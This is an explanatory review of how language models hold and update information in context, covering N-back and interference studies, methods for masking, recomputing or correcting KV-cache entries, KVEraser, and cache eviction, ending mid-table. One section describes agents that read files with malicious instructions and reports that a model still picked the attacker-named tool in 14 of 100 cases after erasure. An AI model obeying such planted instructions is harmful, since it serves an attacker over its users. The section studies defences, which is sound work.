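In an early study of ChatGPT, Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1-, 2- and 3-back tasks, using 50 sequences of 24 letters for each. At 3-back, d′ had fallen to about 1, which they took to mark a model's capacity limit. Human performance also drops sharply at 3-back, so they concluded that ChatGPT had a human-like capacity limit. The measured limit depends on their choice of threshold, however, and GPT-4 did far better on the same test. One of their results also suggests that interference might explain the poor performance. The model remembered the position of an X in a grid better when the grid was larger, possibly because the positions interfered less with each other.

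Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the cause in attention. They trained very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, to do nothing but N-back. Over training, the attention weights gathered at the position N back. To measure how spread out the weights remained, they computed the total entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{t}\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} \log a_{tj}$$

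Here $a_{tj}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$. The entropy is zero if every position puts all its weight on a single token and highest if the weights are equal. As N rose, entropy rose and accuracy fell, so Gong and Zhang suggested that diffuse attention might cause the capacity limit. This was a correlation in a network much simpler than any real language model. Most of their slightly larger networks, with two layers or more heads, scored above 95% at every N.

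Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised the more basic objection that weak models may not be doing the task at all. They reused the letter sequences from the ChatGPT study but had each model name the letter N back before giving its verdict. In 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat named the right letter only 9% of the time, but it almost always named the letter one back. If a person did this, an experimenter would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions. Gemma 2 27B began with correct 2-back answers and drifted to 1-back about halfway through. When Hu and Lewis filled its answer history with 1-back responses, it gave more of them afterwards, so its errors seem to have built on each other.

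The best model Hu and Lewis tested, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back. In 10-back it scored 57%, or 72% after worked examples of all the easier versions, which doesn't fit a capacity of about three. Reciting the last few letters before each answer also raised scores, even for the weakest models, though Hu and Lewis point out that this lets the model rehearse and so changes the task. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all the errors, because Llama's accuracy fell steadily even though it appeared to follow the right rule nearly all the way to 10-back.

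### Where attention goes when the answer is wrong

Dongyu Gong, who was first author on both the ChatGPT study and the small-transformer study, later tested directly whether diffuse attention or interference better explains the failures. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) covers 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved sequences, followed by a test sequence that showed the correct answers to all earlier letters, so errors could not build up. Few models drifted to another task, since a rule with a different N fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and N, all of them small models at 4-back or above.

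Performance still declined, with median d′ falling from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d′ fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Under what Gong calls the precision account, attention cannot single out the target, which is the letter N positions back. Some of the attention weight goes to neighbouring letters, and the model reads the wrong one. Under the interference account, attention reaches the target, but content from other letters mixes with the target's before the model answers. Both accounts predict errors on lures, so Gong had to look inside the models to tell them apart.

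Gong identified the heads that matter most for the task by copying one head's output at a time between two runs with opposite answers. Gong then compared how much attention the top five heads gave to the target's line and to the lines on either side. Attention was on the target about as often when the models were wrong as when they were right. On missed matches, the target's line received at least as much attention as either neighbour in a median of 84% of cases at 2-back, 93% at 3-back and 92% at 4-back, compared with 88% to 91% on matches the models answered correctly. In roughly half of the misses, the heads' outputs already pointed to the wrong answer even though their attention was on the target. In about another third, the outputs pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

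The attention evidence is weakest for Qwen2.5-14B, which is an important exception because it is the model most like today's. Its top five heads were off target in 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. This may be because larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five are less representative of the whole model. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered d′ by only 0.21 in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models.

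In 91% to 96% of false alarms on lures, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. Gong's explanation is that the heads search by content, so they attend to wherever the current letter appeared before, which on a lure trial is the lure. To avoid the error, the model also needs to use how far back the letter appeared.

The models did encode where the repeated letter was, but their answers made little use of this information. Gong trained a linear probe to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. The score was the probability that a random match ranks above a random lure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached a median of 1.00 at 2-back and 0.98 at 3-back, while the models' own preference for "match" reached only 0.63 and 0.58. Among the lures that the models wrongly called matches, the probe correctly identified 95% at 2-back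 and 86% at 3-back.

### Sharpening attention and suppressing competing letters

If attention were too diffuse, sharpening it should help. Gong sharpened it by dividing the attention scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the "Time flies fast" example, a temperature of 0.67 would raise the weight on "flies" from 0.67 to 0.78. To test interference, Gong found the directions in the residual stream that encode which letter is present and removed half of the letter information from every earlier item except the target. The medians below cover 2-back to 4-back, except those for flattening attention and removing the target's letter, which cover only 2-back and 3-back.

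| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten attention in the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Halve the letter information of competing items | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |

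Suppressing the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.3. Sharpening attention was no better when Gong applied one temperature to every head at once. Slightly flatter attention worked best in 19 of 30 cases, and sharper attention worked best in only two.

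Gong explains the small effect of sharpening with a simple model of the decision. Let $S$ be how far the target's own content separates matches from non-matches, and let $\beta$ be the competing letters' average effect on that separation, which is negative because lures make non-matches look like matches. Let $\sigma_D^2$ be the variance that the competing letters add and $\sigma_z^2$ the variance from everything else. Removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the competing content gives:

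$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $S$ is 3, $\beta$ is −0.6 and both variances are 1. With nothing removed, d′ is 1.70. Removing half of the competing content raises it to 2.41. But many heads in many layers contribute that content, and sharpening one head can remove only its own share, which is small if the head already attends mostly to the target. If sharpening removes 5% of the total, d′ rises only to 1.76. The model is incomplete, because it predicts that removing all the competing content should raise d′ more than removing half, but in practice complete removal raised it by 0.46 and removing half raised it by 0.60.

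The suppression experiment shows that competing letters cause errors, but not whether they do so by drawing attention away from the target or by mixing with its content afterwards. Suppression probably affects attention too, since a head that attends to k's should respond less to a k with half its letter information missing. The intervention also does part of the task for the model, because the target has to be identified in advance so that it can be spared. The attention measurements suggest mixing for missed matches, but for false alarms on lures, attention had usually gone to the lure.

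Suppression helped larger models more. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the 2.42 that the unmodified model reached at 2-back. Interference therefore did not become less important as models grew, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

### What small transformers add

Gong also trained 300 one-layer transformers of the kind that had inspired the diffuse-attention account. Performance again declined with N, from a d′ of 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back, but failure to find the right position was not the main reason.

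A single attention layer without a residual stream outputs a weighted sum of values, and a sum with fixed weights cannot show whether two letters are the same. Suppose the alphabet has two letters, a and b, and the current letter $x$ contributes $f(x)$ to the decision while the target $y$ contributes $g(y)$. The two matches, aa and bb, have a combined score of $f(a)+g(a)+f(b)+g(b)$. The two non-matches, ab and ba, have the same combined score, so no threshold can put both matches above both non-matches. When Gong fixed attention on the current letter and the target, which are the correct positions, d′ dropped to almost zero.

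The one-layer models can detect a match only if their attention weights change when the letters are the same. Their d′ correlated fairly well with the size of this change (rank correlation 0.62), but not with how well attention separated the correct position from its neighbours (−0.05). Sharpening these models' attention lowered their d′ at 1-back from 2.70 to 2.20.

With two layers and a residual stream, the decline disappeared. One layer can copy the letter from N back into the current position, and the next can compare the two letters directly. With learned position codes, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N, and with the rotary codes that most current models use, it stayed between 4.5 and 5.9. A transformer trained for N-back can therefore do it well. Since storing entries and attending to them does not by itself cause the decline, the decline in general-purpose language models must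 come from what they have learned to do with those entries.

### Recalling the latest of many values

In N-back, the distance determines what counts as a match. In another test from psychology, people only have to report the most recent value of something that has changed repeatedly. They find this harder when they have learned many earlier values, an effect called proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts the test for language models. Its prompts contain 46 categories, or keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", and each key receives 3 to 400 values in turn. The updates for different keys are mixed together, and the model must report the last value of each key.

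Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized models started near 100%, but all but one scored zero at 400 updates per key. The largest models declined more slowly. When errors were rare, the wrong answers were usually values from just before the correct one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list, and eventually some had never appeared in it.

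More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length the same. All 46 keys received 125 or 350 updates, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys, but its accuracy was below 5% with all 46. Length alone therefore can't explain the failures. But this control changes how many answers the model must give while the number of old values stays the same, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those values.

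In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied how often one variable changed, using unrelated lines to keep the prompt length fixed. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the prompt contained no earlier values of that variable. When earlier values were present, it made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it answered with an old value of the right variable.

Guo and colleagues also found that the current value was still readable inside the models when they answered with an old one. A linear probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3% to 6% in a control with shuffled labels. Here, however, attention did shift toward the old values. Of the attention Qwen gave to old and current values together, the share going to old values was 19 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers.

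The softmax shows how many old values can win together even if the current value has the highest score. If $k$ old values each score $s_o$ and the current value scores $s_c$, the current value's share of the attention between them is:

$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k\,e^{s_o}}$$

If $k$ old values all have the same score, the current value must outscore them by the natural logarithm of $k$ to receive half of the attention. That margin is 1.4 for four old values and 5.5 for 256, and each doubling adds 0.7. This would fit the logarithmic decline that Wang and Sun found, although real models have many layers and heads, and their old values do not all have the same score.

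Guo and colleagues then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads. Accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 42% to 89%. The software had to identify the current value first, so this, like Gong's suppression of competing letters, is more a test of the cause than a practical fix. The result doesn't contradict Gong's finding that sharpening hardly helps, because sharpening widens the existing differences between a head's attention scores, while Guo and colleagues changed which positions scored higher. An old value also resembles a lure in N-back, since both match a search by content and are wrong only in their position.

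People can set aside outdated information when told to, so Wang and Sun tried inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. It helped very little, and errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a question about the current values and an invented reply, then present the remaining updates as if they belonged to a new task. With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But accuracy still fell as updates accumulated. *Learning to Forget* (2026) traces the problem to the KV cache, where every entry takes part in attention and nothing selectively inhibits the outdated ones. This is one reason to try editing them out.

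### How newer models do

*PI-LLM Bench*, Wang and Sun's dataset page, reports that newer models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4 fail in the same way. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared 39 models on a similar test with 46 keys. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% when each key appeared 3 times to 3% when it appeared 300 times. But the models differed greatly. On a score that combines accuracy across all levels and has a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus got 170, GPT-5 got 99 and the reasoning model o1 got only 22.

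These scores should be read with some caution. In the companion test, which asked for the first value, o1 and GPT-5 both scored 186.4, even though o1's accuracy at the heaviest load was 100% and GPT-5's was 38%. GPT-5 should have scored several points lower under the paper's formula.

Guo and colleagues tested models on an easier version of the task, in which they had to report only one value. After 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both allowed to reason before answering, were right in all 36 cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34. GPT-4o was right in only 3 or 4, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning. Wang and Sun had found that chain of thought mostly didn't help the models of early 2025. The newer results suggest that reasoning can help, at least when the model needs only one value, although the newer models also differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

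Models still fail on harder histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which 2,048 operations move items between 16 slots, and asked what a particular slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit before finishing. Both were right every time when the prompt included the final contents. This is a different kind of difficulty, because the answer isn't in the log and the model has to derive it by following a long series of moves, which a person would probably do with pen and paper.

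### Do similar mistakes have similar causes?

N-back scores that fall as N rises are weak evidence that models and people share a mechanism, because models can produce that pattern in several ways. Qwen 1.5 14B did badly because it was doing a different task. One-layer transformers did badly because they could compare letters only through their attention weights. Most of the models in Gong's study attended to the target and still missed the match. Scores alone are not enough to tell these failures apart or to determine which of them, if any, resembles a person's.

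The same problem arises with word length. People remember fewer long words than short ones, and Wang and Sun found that accuracy dropped below 40% in every model when each value grew from one word to ten. They take this as evidence of a single limited resource similar to human working memory. But the classic explanation for the human effect is that long words take longer to rehearse silently, and a transformer does not rehearse its cache. A longer answer also gives the model more tokens to get wrong.

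In comparable experiments, new learning usually disrupts people's older memories more than old learning disrupts new ones. Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite in all 39 models, which recalled the first value better than the latest. They suggest that early tokens have an advantage because every later token can attend to them. This difference makes it less likely that the models' errors and people's share a mechanism, but doesn't rule it out, because the human result depends on the details of the experiment.

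Wang and Sun's comparison with people is also hard to interpret. They cite experiments in which human recall levels off as old values accumulate, and the dataset page gives human accuracy on the task as over 99%. The task's difficulty for people depends largely on whether they can look back at the list, which has 18,400 entries at the heaviest load. A person with the written list only has to find the last entry for each key, which is very different from having to remember everything.

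Human and model memory failures are similar at a more general level. Some theories of human working memory also hold that items remain available and compete when a person tries to use one of them. Gong points out that researchers can check this more directly in a model, by observing both where attention went and what the model did with the result. This supports describing both kinds of failure as interference, but it doesn't show that brains and transformers produce interference in the same way.

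Later tokens can't overwrite cached entries, so a model that cannot report the first value must be failing to retrieve or use it. This contradicts Chattaraj and Raj's proposal that such failures occur because later values partly overwrite the first. The drop in Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy when it has to report more keys likewise reflects a limit on use, not storage.

Digit span, one of the oldest memory tests, offers a simple way to separate holding information from rearranging it. A person repeats a list of digits in order in the forward version and in reverse in the backward version. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models were nearly perfect forward but did much worse backward. The digits were equally available in both versions, so storage cannot explain the difference. Interference during the rearranging might explain it, but models may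 also have had less practice at reversing, since they process far more text that repeats earlier material in order than text that reverses it. Backward span also correlated with scores on two tests of abstract reasoning, Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1, but with only 15 models, that could just mean that the more capable ones did better on everything.

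## Can a model revise or forget what it has stored?

When a fact changes partway through a text, the cache entries for the old statement remain and can interfere with those for the new one. Engineers can hide the old entries, delete them or recompute the entries that follow, and each helps with some questions. But the old entries often contain details the model still needs, and the outdated statement usually affects later entries too. No method tested so far reliably removes an outdated value while keeping everything else that depends on the same text.

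### How people update working memory

Taylor, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources*, give the example of a shopper remembering a list who gets a call to buy apple juice instead of orange juice. The shopper has to discard one item and use the freed capacity for another. *Removing information from working memory with a delay* describes updating as removing old information and encoding new information. If removal works, the old item should become harder to recall and the remaining items easier.

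Psychologists test whether people can remove items from working memory by showing them about six words, with a cue after each one that tells them whether they can forget it. In *Forget For Now, but Remember Later*, removal helped but was incomplete. People who could drop some of the words remembered the others much better than when they had to keep the whole list, but somewhat worse than when the list was short from the start.

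One explanation is that people partly unbind the old item, weakening its association with its place in the list without erasing the item. *Bindings for Action* describes a model of how people hold task rules, in which the same learning step removes an old association and forms a new one. If a red light used to call for the left key and now calls for the right, that step weakens the first link and strengthens the second. Ordinary decoding in a transformer has no such step, so the entries for "orange juice" would stay unchanged, along with any notes based on them.

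### Four operations on an outdated record

| Operation | Entries for the old record | Entries after the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | Unchanged and readable | Unchanged |
| Mask the record | Stored, but receive no attention | Unchanged |
| Mask only the old value | Only the value receives no attention | Unchanged |
| Delete the text and recompute | Gone | Computed again without the record |

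To mask an entry, the software sets its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero and the other weights increase to keep the total at one. In the "Time flies fast" example, masking "flies" would raise the weight on "Time" from 0.09 to 0.27 and the weight on "fast" from 0.24 to 0.73. Masking frees no memory, because the entry's vectors stay in the cache.

Recomputation is expensive when a lot of text follows the deleted record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, whose first author is not the Li of *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, count the query-key comparisons for building $L$ new entries after $P$ existing ones:

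$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} (P + i) = LP + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

Suppose a 100-token record has 1,000 tokens before it and 30,000 after it. Deleting the record and recomputing the tokens after it takes about 480 million comparisons for each head in each layer, while appending a 30-token correction takes less than 1 million.

### "12 hours", then "18; use the earlier unit"

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared these operations. In one example, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes it to "18; use the earlier unit". The answer to a question about the current duration is 18 hours, and the answer to one about the past duration is 12 hours. The first record is outdated, but it is the only one that states the unit.

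They tested eight models on 60 updates of this kind. Part of the test measured how strongly each model preferred the new answer to the old one:

$$m = \log p(\text{18 hours}) - \log p(\text{12 hours})$$

Masking the whole first record raised $m$ in all eight models, by 7.06 to 22.81 compared with masking the same number of irrelevant tokens. These are natural logarithms, so even the smallest increase multiplies the odds in favour of the new answer by more than a thousand. But six of the eight models gave fewer complete answers, meaning answers that had the right number, unit and format and ended normally.

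A model's preference for one answer over another can grow even as both become less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "18 hours" a probability of 0.9 and "12 hours" 0.045. If masking changes these to 0.3 and 0.00001, $m$ rises by 7.3 even though the correct answer is now only a third as likely. Similarly, in seven of the eight models, the probability of the correct answer fell on average, but that of the old answer fell further.

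Of the 198 lost answers, 95 had a missing, vague or wrong unit, or a similar fault. The other 103 came from two Gemma models that gave the complete correct quantity and then kept writing until they reached the length limit. Zhou and colleagues count these 103 answers as failures, which is reasonable for a deployed system, but the models had clearly not lost the unit.

Masking only the number "12" preserved all 60 answers in every model. Each attribute in this test had just one unit, so a model might sometimes have guessed the unit from the attribute. In a comparison on Qwen3-32B, however, guessing rarely worked. The model gave 60 complete answers out of 60 when only the old number was masked, 36 when the whole record was masked, and 3 when the record was deleted and the rest recomputed. The unit was unavailable in the text in the last two cases, and their results most likely differed because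 entries after the masked record still held some information about the unit.

### Where does a fact reside?

A larger experiment tested this more directly, using 600 cases from MQuAKE, a collection of questions that require two to four linked facts. In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then changes the character's creator to Stanton. The model should now answer Pixar when asked who employs Abe Sapien's creator, but Dark Horse Comics when the question is about the earlier records.

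Masking the original creator record hides the link between Abe Sapien and Mignola. The model can still attend to the statement that Mignola works for Dark Horse, and the software computed that statement's entries while the link was visible. Zhou and colleagues then either rebuilt all the later entries with the record hidden and every position unchanged, or closed the gap by moving the later entries to new positions without changing their content.

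| Model and question | Record masked | Later entries moved | Later entries rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, current | 86.3% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, historical | 74.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, current | 66.3% | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, historical | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, current | 84.2% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, historical | 82.3% | 82.2% | 44.8% |

Moving the entries made little difference, but rebuilding them lowered scores on historical questions by 20 to 41 percentage points. Rebuilding them also improved current answers in both Qwen models. Llama's gain of about 3 points was small enough to be due to chance.

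The creator fact is therefore partly in entries for text that does not state it. It is also partly in the record's own entries, because masking those lowered historical accuracy by 6 to 15 points compared with full access. Nearly all of the net loss from deleting the record and recomputing occurred in the 520 of 600 cases where the historical answer's name was still in the remaining text. The models had lost the connection that made Dark Horse the right name to choose.

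General knowledge could explain some of the correct historical answers, since Mignola did create Abe Sapien. But masking still beat recomputation on questions that each model got wrong when it had no history, so the extra information must have come from the cache. The later entries that helped with historical questions could also interfere with current ones, which explains why recomputing those entries improved answers about the current state.

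### Outdated for one question, needed for another

Masking only the value was less reliable here than in the "12 hours" test. The old value in these linked facts was a person or a place rather than a number. Compared with masking the whole record, masking only the value gave 28 and 37 more correct answers about current facts out of 1,800 in the two Qwen models, but 182 fewer in Llama. In all three models, accuracy on questions about the past stayed lower than with full access.

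A record can also be outdated for one purpose and still be needed for another. If Mary drops a ball in the kitchen and then goes to the garden, the model still needs the record of her kitchen visit to locate the ball, even though she has left. Masking everything except each person's latest movement reduced the number of correct answers by 17 to 25 on 100 historical questions of this type, with the events scattered through about 32,000 tokens of book text. A rule that also kept the movements needed to locate objects reduced it by only one to three.

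The contrast was even larger for revisions of Wikipedia articles. Qwen3.8-27B gave complete answers to 68.3% of questions about past versions and the changes between them. That share fell to 14.1% when the mask covered all earlier versions, but only to 66.2% when it covered just the passages that later editors had replaced or deleted. Deleting the earlier versions and recomputing gave 21.3%. Nearly all the questions were about the past or about changes, so this test heavily favours keeping old text.

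Recomputation did best on questions about the present. Zhou and colleagues tested two models on histories of roughly 39,000 to 80,000 tokens with hundreds of updates, and used GPT-5.6 to grade the answers.

| Model | Full access | Old records masked | Old records deleted, rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90.1% | 80.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 29.5% | 49.6% | 71.3% |

With full access, Gemma often gave the old value, and masking corrected many of these errors. Qwen rarely made them. Qwen lost 43 complete answers under masking. In 37 of these cases, it reached the length limit while repeatedly checking records, which suggests that masking disrupted its search. The two histories share many facts, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

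These experiments mostly specified which records were outdated, but a real system would have to identify them. Two models used as detectors identified every replacement in 300 artificial cases, but even with perfect labels, masking whole records led to lost historical answers. On natural text, masks chosen by a detector had no clear advantage over random masks in any of 14 comparisons. Choosing a useful mask also requires information about what people will later ask.

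### Correcting the cache without removing anything

The simplest alternative is to leave the old record alone and tell the model that the record is wrong. In the experiments that showed how models store notes, Li did this by adding an erratum shortly before the final instruction, stating that the account role had just changed to "suspended_user" and that this overrode any earlier value. The table compares the erratum with other corrections on eight tasks, where Qwen3-8B had to answer without reasoning first.

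| Correction | Probability of the right decision | Share of the prompt computed again |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole prompt | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rewrite the prompt so that the field comes last | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| Append an erratum | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Recompute the tokens whose entries changed most | 0.13 | 14.5% |
| Refresh only the field | 0.00 | 0.6% |
| Leave the old cache as it is | 0.00 | 0% |

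The erratum worked even though the old field and all the notes based on it were still in the cache. Recomputing the most changed entries took slightly more work and nearly always failed. According to Li, this is because the entries that change most don't necessarily store the conclusion. When the software instead recomputed the entries with the greatest effect on the decision, about four were enough for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B needed more than 64.

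Refreshing only the field is enough if the model reasons in text first, as Qwen3-8B did in the earlier test. Li confirmed this with facts in a user profile. When models reasoned before answering, changing only the fact's cache entries produced the correct decision 92% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B, 99% in Qwen3-4B and 100% in Qwen3-14B. With an unedited cache, the models almost never reached the correct decision. On Llama 3.1 8B, the erratum was more reliable than refreshing the field, so the success of refreshing only the field depends on whether the model's reasoning returns to that part of the text.

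The wording of an erratum also matters. Restating the new value worked about as well as an explicit override, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and think again lowered the probability of the right decision to 0.81.

A long conversation may need many errata. Li changed one field on each of 28 turns, added an erratum each time, and compared the growing cache with one computed from scratch from the same text, including the errata. The two caches produced similar predictions, and the difference did not grow over the turns. But even with the freshly computed cache, accuracy was only 52% to 82%, depending on the model. The test therefore shows that old vectors did not cause a growing error, but it does not show that models can reliably follow a long series of corrections.

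Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, found further drawbacks to appending corrections. Appending one to a 9,200-token history took 77 milliseconds, compared with 1,033 for full recomputation, but it also pulled answers about the past towards the new value. Even an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Some corrections in ordinary language worked only 55% of the time, while a structured format worked at least 98% of the time. The 55% result is harder to reconcile with the errata that worked every time on eight tasks, which suggests that developers would need to test their correction format on the model they use.

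The effects of an erratum can at least be confined to one conversation. Li also tried changing the model's weights so that it would treat one order as shipped. The change worked for that order, but the model then wrongly treated every other pending order in the test as shipped, and half of its answers to a set of unrelated decisions changed.

### Cancelling what cannot be removed

A correction isn't enough when an agent has read a file containing malicious instructions and its operator wants it to behave as if it had never seen the file. Deleting the cache entries for the instructions would not achieve this, because later entries may contain information derived from them.

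KVEraser is meant to solve this without recomputing the later text. It replaces the unwanted entries with new ones designed to cancel the influence that remains. For a later token $t$, the intended effect in one attention layer is roughly:

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{erased}} \hat{a}_{tj}\hat{v}_j \;\approx\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{later}} \left(\tilde{a}_{tj}\tilde{v}_j - a_{tj}v_j\right)$$

On the right, the terms with a tilde are what the later entries would contribute if the unwanted text had never been there, and the plain terms are what they contribute now. The replacement entries on the left should supply the difference. For example, if the later entries contribute 0.8 in one direction and would have contributed 0.1 without the unwanted text, the replacements need to contribute −0.7. Li and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not enforce it. They use LoRA to train a small addition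 to the model that produces the replacements, and reward it when the model continues as it would have from a clean prompt.

In the main test, a text contains two "magic numbers" with the same label, and the model has to report only the later one after the earlier one is erased. The other tests place a misleading passage in a long document and ask a question about the document. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

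| Method | Numbers, 1,000 tokens | Numbers, 32,000 tokens | Three sets of document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and recompute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 90–94% |
| Recompute 15% of the later text, starting at the deletion | 22% | 29% | 79–91% |
| Delete the entries and move the rest | 0% | 3% | 63–79% |
| Tell the model to ignore the text | 5% | 51% | 33–64% |

The document questions were limited to ones the model could answer from a clean text, so recomputation scores 100% by design. The very low scores for deleting entries do not necessarily mean that the erased number survived. In the corresponding test on Qwen3-8B, the model often gave the correct number followed by others that matched neither it nor the erased one, so the deletion had damaged the answer without bringing back the old value.

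As the context grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's running time on Qwen3-8B rose by 30%, while recomputation took 17.6 times as long. But on 100 examples with malicious instructions, Qwen3-8B still chose the wrong tool 14 times, each time the one named by the attacker. The later entries still reflect the erased text, so KVEraser can make a model behave as if it had forgotten something without removing all trace of it. That may be good enough for an outdated search result, but it is a weak guarantee against an attack or for meeting a legal duty to delete personal data.

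Cai and Cai asked whether the same residue could be useful as memory. Their method, Event-KV, keeps the entries for selected events and drops the rest. In one example, an event sets register S to "online" and a later event states only that register M mirrors S. They removed the first event's entries, kept the second event's, and asked the model for the value of M. To check where the answer came from, they repeated the test with S originally set to "offline" and all other words and positions unchanged.

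On Qwen3-8B, the answer changed with the removed value in 99 pairs and in the opposite direction in none. In a larger repetition with 256 pairs, the answers differed in only 131, and 130 of these followed the removed value. These results do not show that the information always survived in usable form.

Whether the model could use the value also depended on how the later event was worded. The model recovered the state 94% of the time when a flag "was made consistent with" a check, but only 52% of the time, which is about chance, when the flag "was written from" it. A linear probe could read the state from the stored values almost perfectly in both cases. Event-KV also worked much better for choices between two options than for more detailed information. With four options the model did no better than guessing, and it never recovered an exact three-digit number.

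The influence that KVEraser has to cancel is often too limited to be a dependable memory. In real conversations, Cai and Cai found no measurable benefit from entries that happened to mention a removed fact without stating it. In 242 of 247 recorded agent tasks, the answer was still available after the software dropped the tool output where it first appeared, but in 232 of those cases the same value also appeared elsewhere as ordinary text. An operator who wants a model to forget something should therefore look for written copies before looking for traces in the vectors.

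### What each kind of updating loses

If the software appends a correction, a model can adopt the new value without losing the old one, but the old value can still interfere and the correction can distort answers about the past. Masking the old value makes it harder to use, but it also hides any unit, place or link that appears only in the masked text, and it doesn't change later cache entries that may carry information from that text. Recomputing the cache without the old record is the only one of these operations that removes the record's influence on the rest of the cache, provided that no other text repeats it. Recomputing takes extra computation and removes connections that questions about the past may need.

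Keeping two caches avoids some of this trade-off. Zhou and colleagues calculated that using the original cache for questions explicitly about the past and the recomputed one for all others would raise accuracy on the MQuAKE questions by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points over the best single method. This requires storing both caches and identifying which questions are about the past.

Human updating is also imperfect, since people who discard some words from a list remember the rest less well than if the discarded words had never appeared. But they can drop a word and free some capacity for others without starting the list again. In a standard transformer, dropping a cache entry frees memory, but clearing its effects from the remaining entries requires recomputing them.

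## What changes when the store has a fixed size?

An ordinary KV cache grows with the text, while a person can hold only a few items in mind. Engineers can cap the cache in several ways, usually to save hardware memory, but any cap loses some information. This gives language models something like forgetting, though what they forget depends heavily on the design. A reasoning model can lose about three-quarters of its cache and still solve most of the problems it solved before, as long as the software keeps the prompt. It is much more likely to lose a fact that the text states only once.

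### How eviction chooses what to drop

Eviction permanently deletes cache entries once their number reaches a budget. Unlike masking, it frees memory, and unlike recomputation, it leaves the remaining entries unchanged. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. Each key-value head keeps a fixed number of entries plus a small buffer of the newest ones. When the buffer is full, the software scores every entry outside it, keeps the highest-scoring ones and deletes the rest.

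The methods differ mainly in the score. H2O adds up all the attention an entry has received since the model stored it, while SnapKV counts only the attention from the last $w$ queries:

$$s_i^{\text{H2O}} = \sum_{u=i}^{t} a_{ui}, \qquad s_i^{\text{SnapKV}} = \sum_{u=t-w+1}^{t} a_{ui}$$

Here $a_{ui}$ is the weight that position $u$ gives to entry $i$, and $t$ is the current position. The original SnapKV shortens a long prompt before the model answers. It selects entries using the queries at the end of the prompt, where the question usually is, so in effect the selection depends on the current question. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, whatever their attention scores. It keeps the first few because models tend to put surplus attention on them regardless of their content.

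Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head has four entries and room for two.

| Entry, oldest first | Weight from query 1 | Weight from query 2 | Weight from query 3 | Total |
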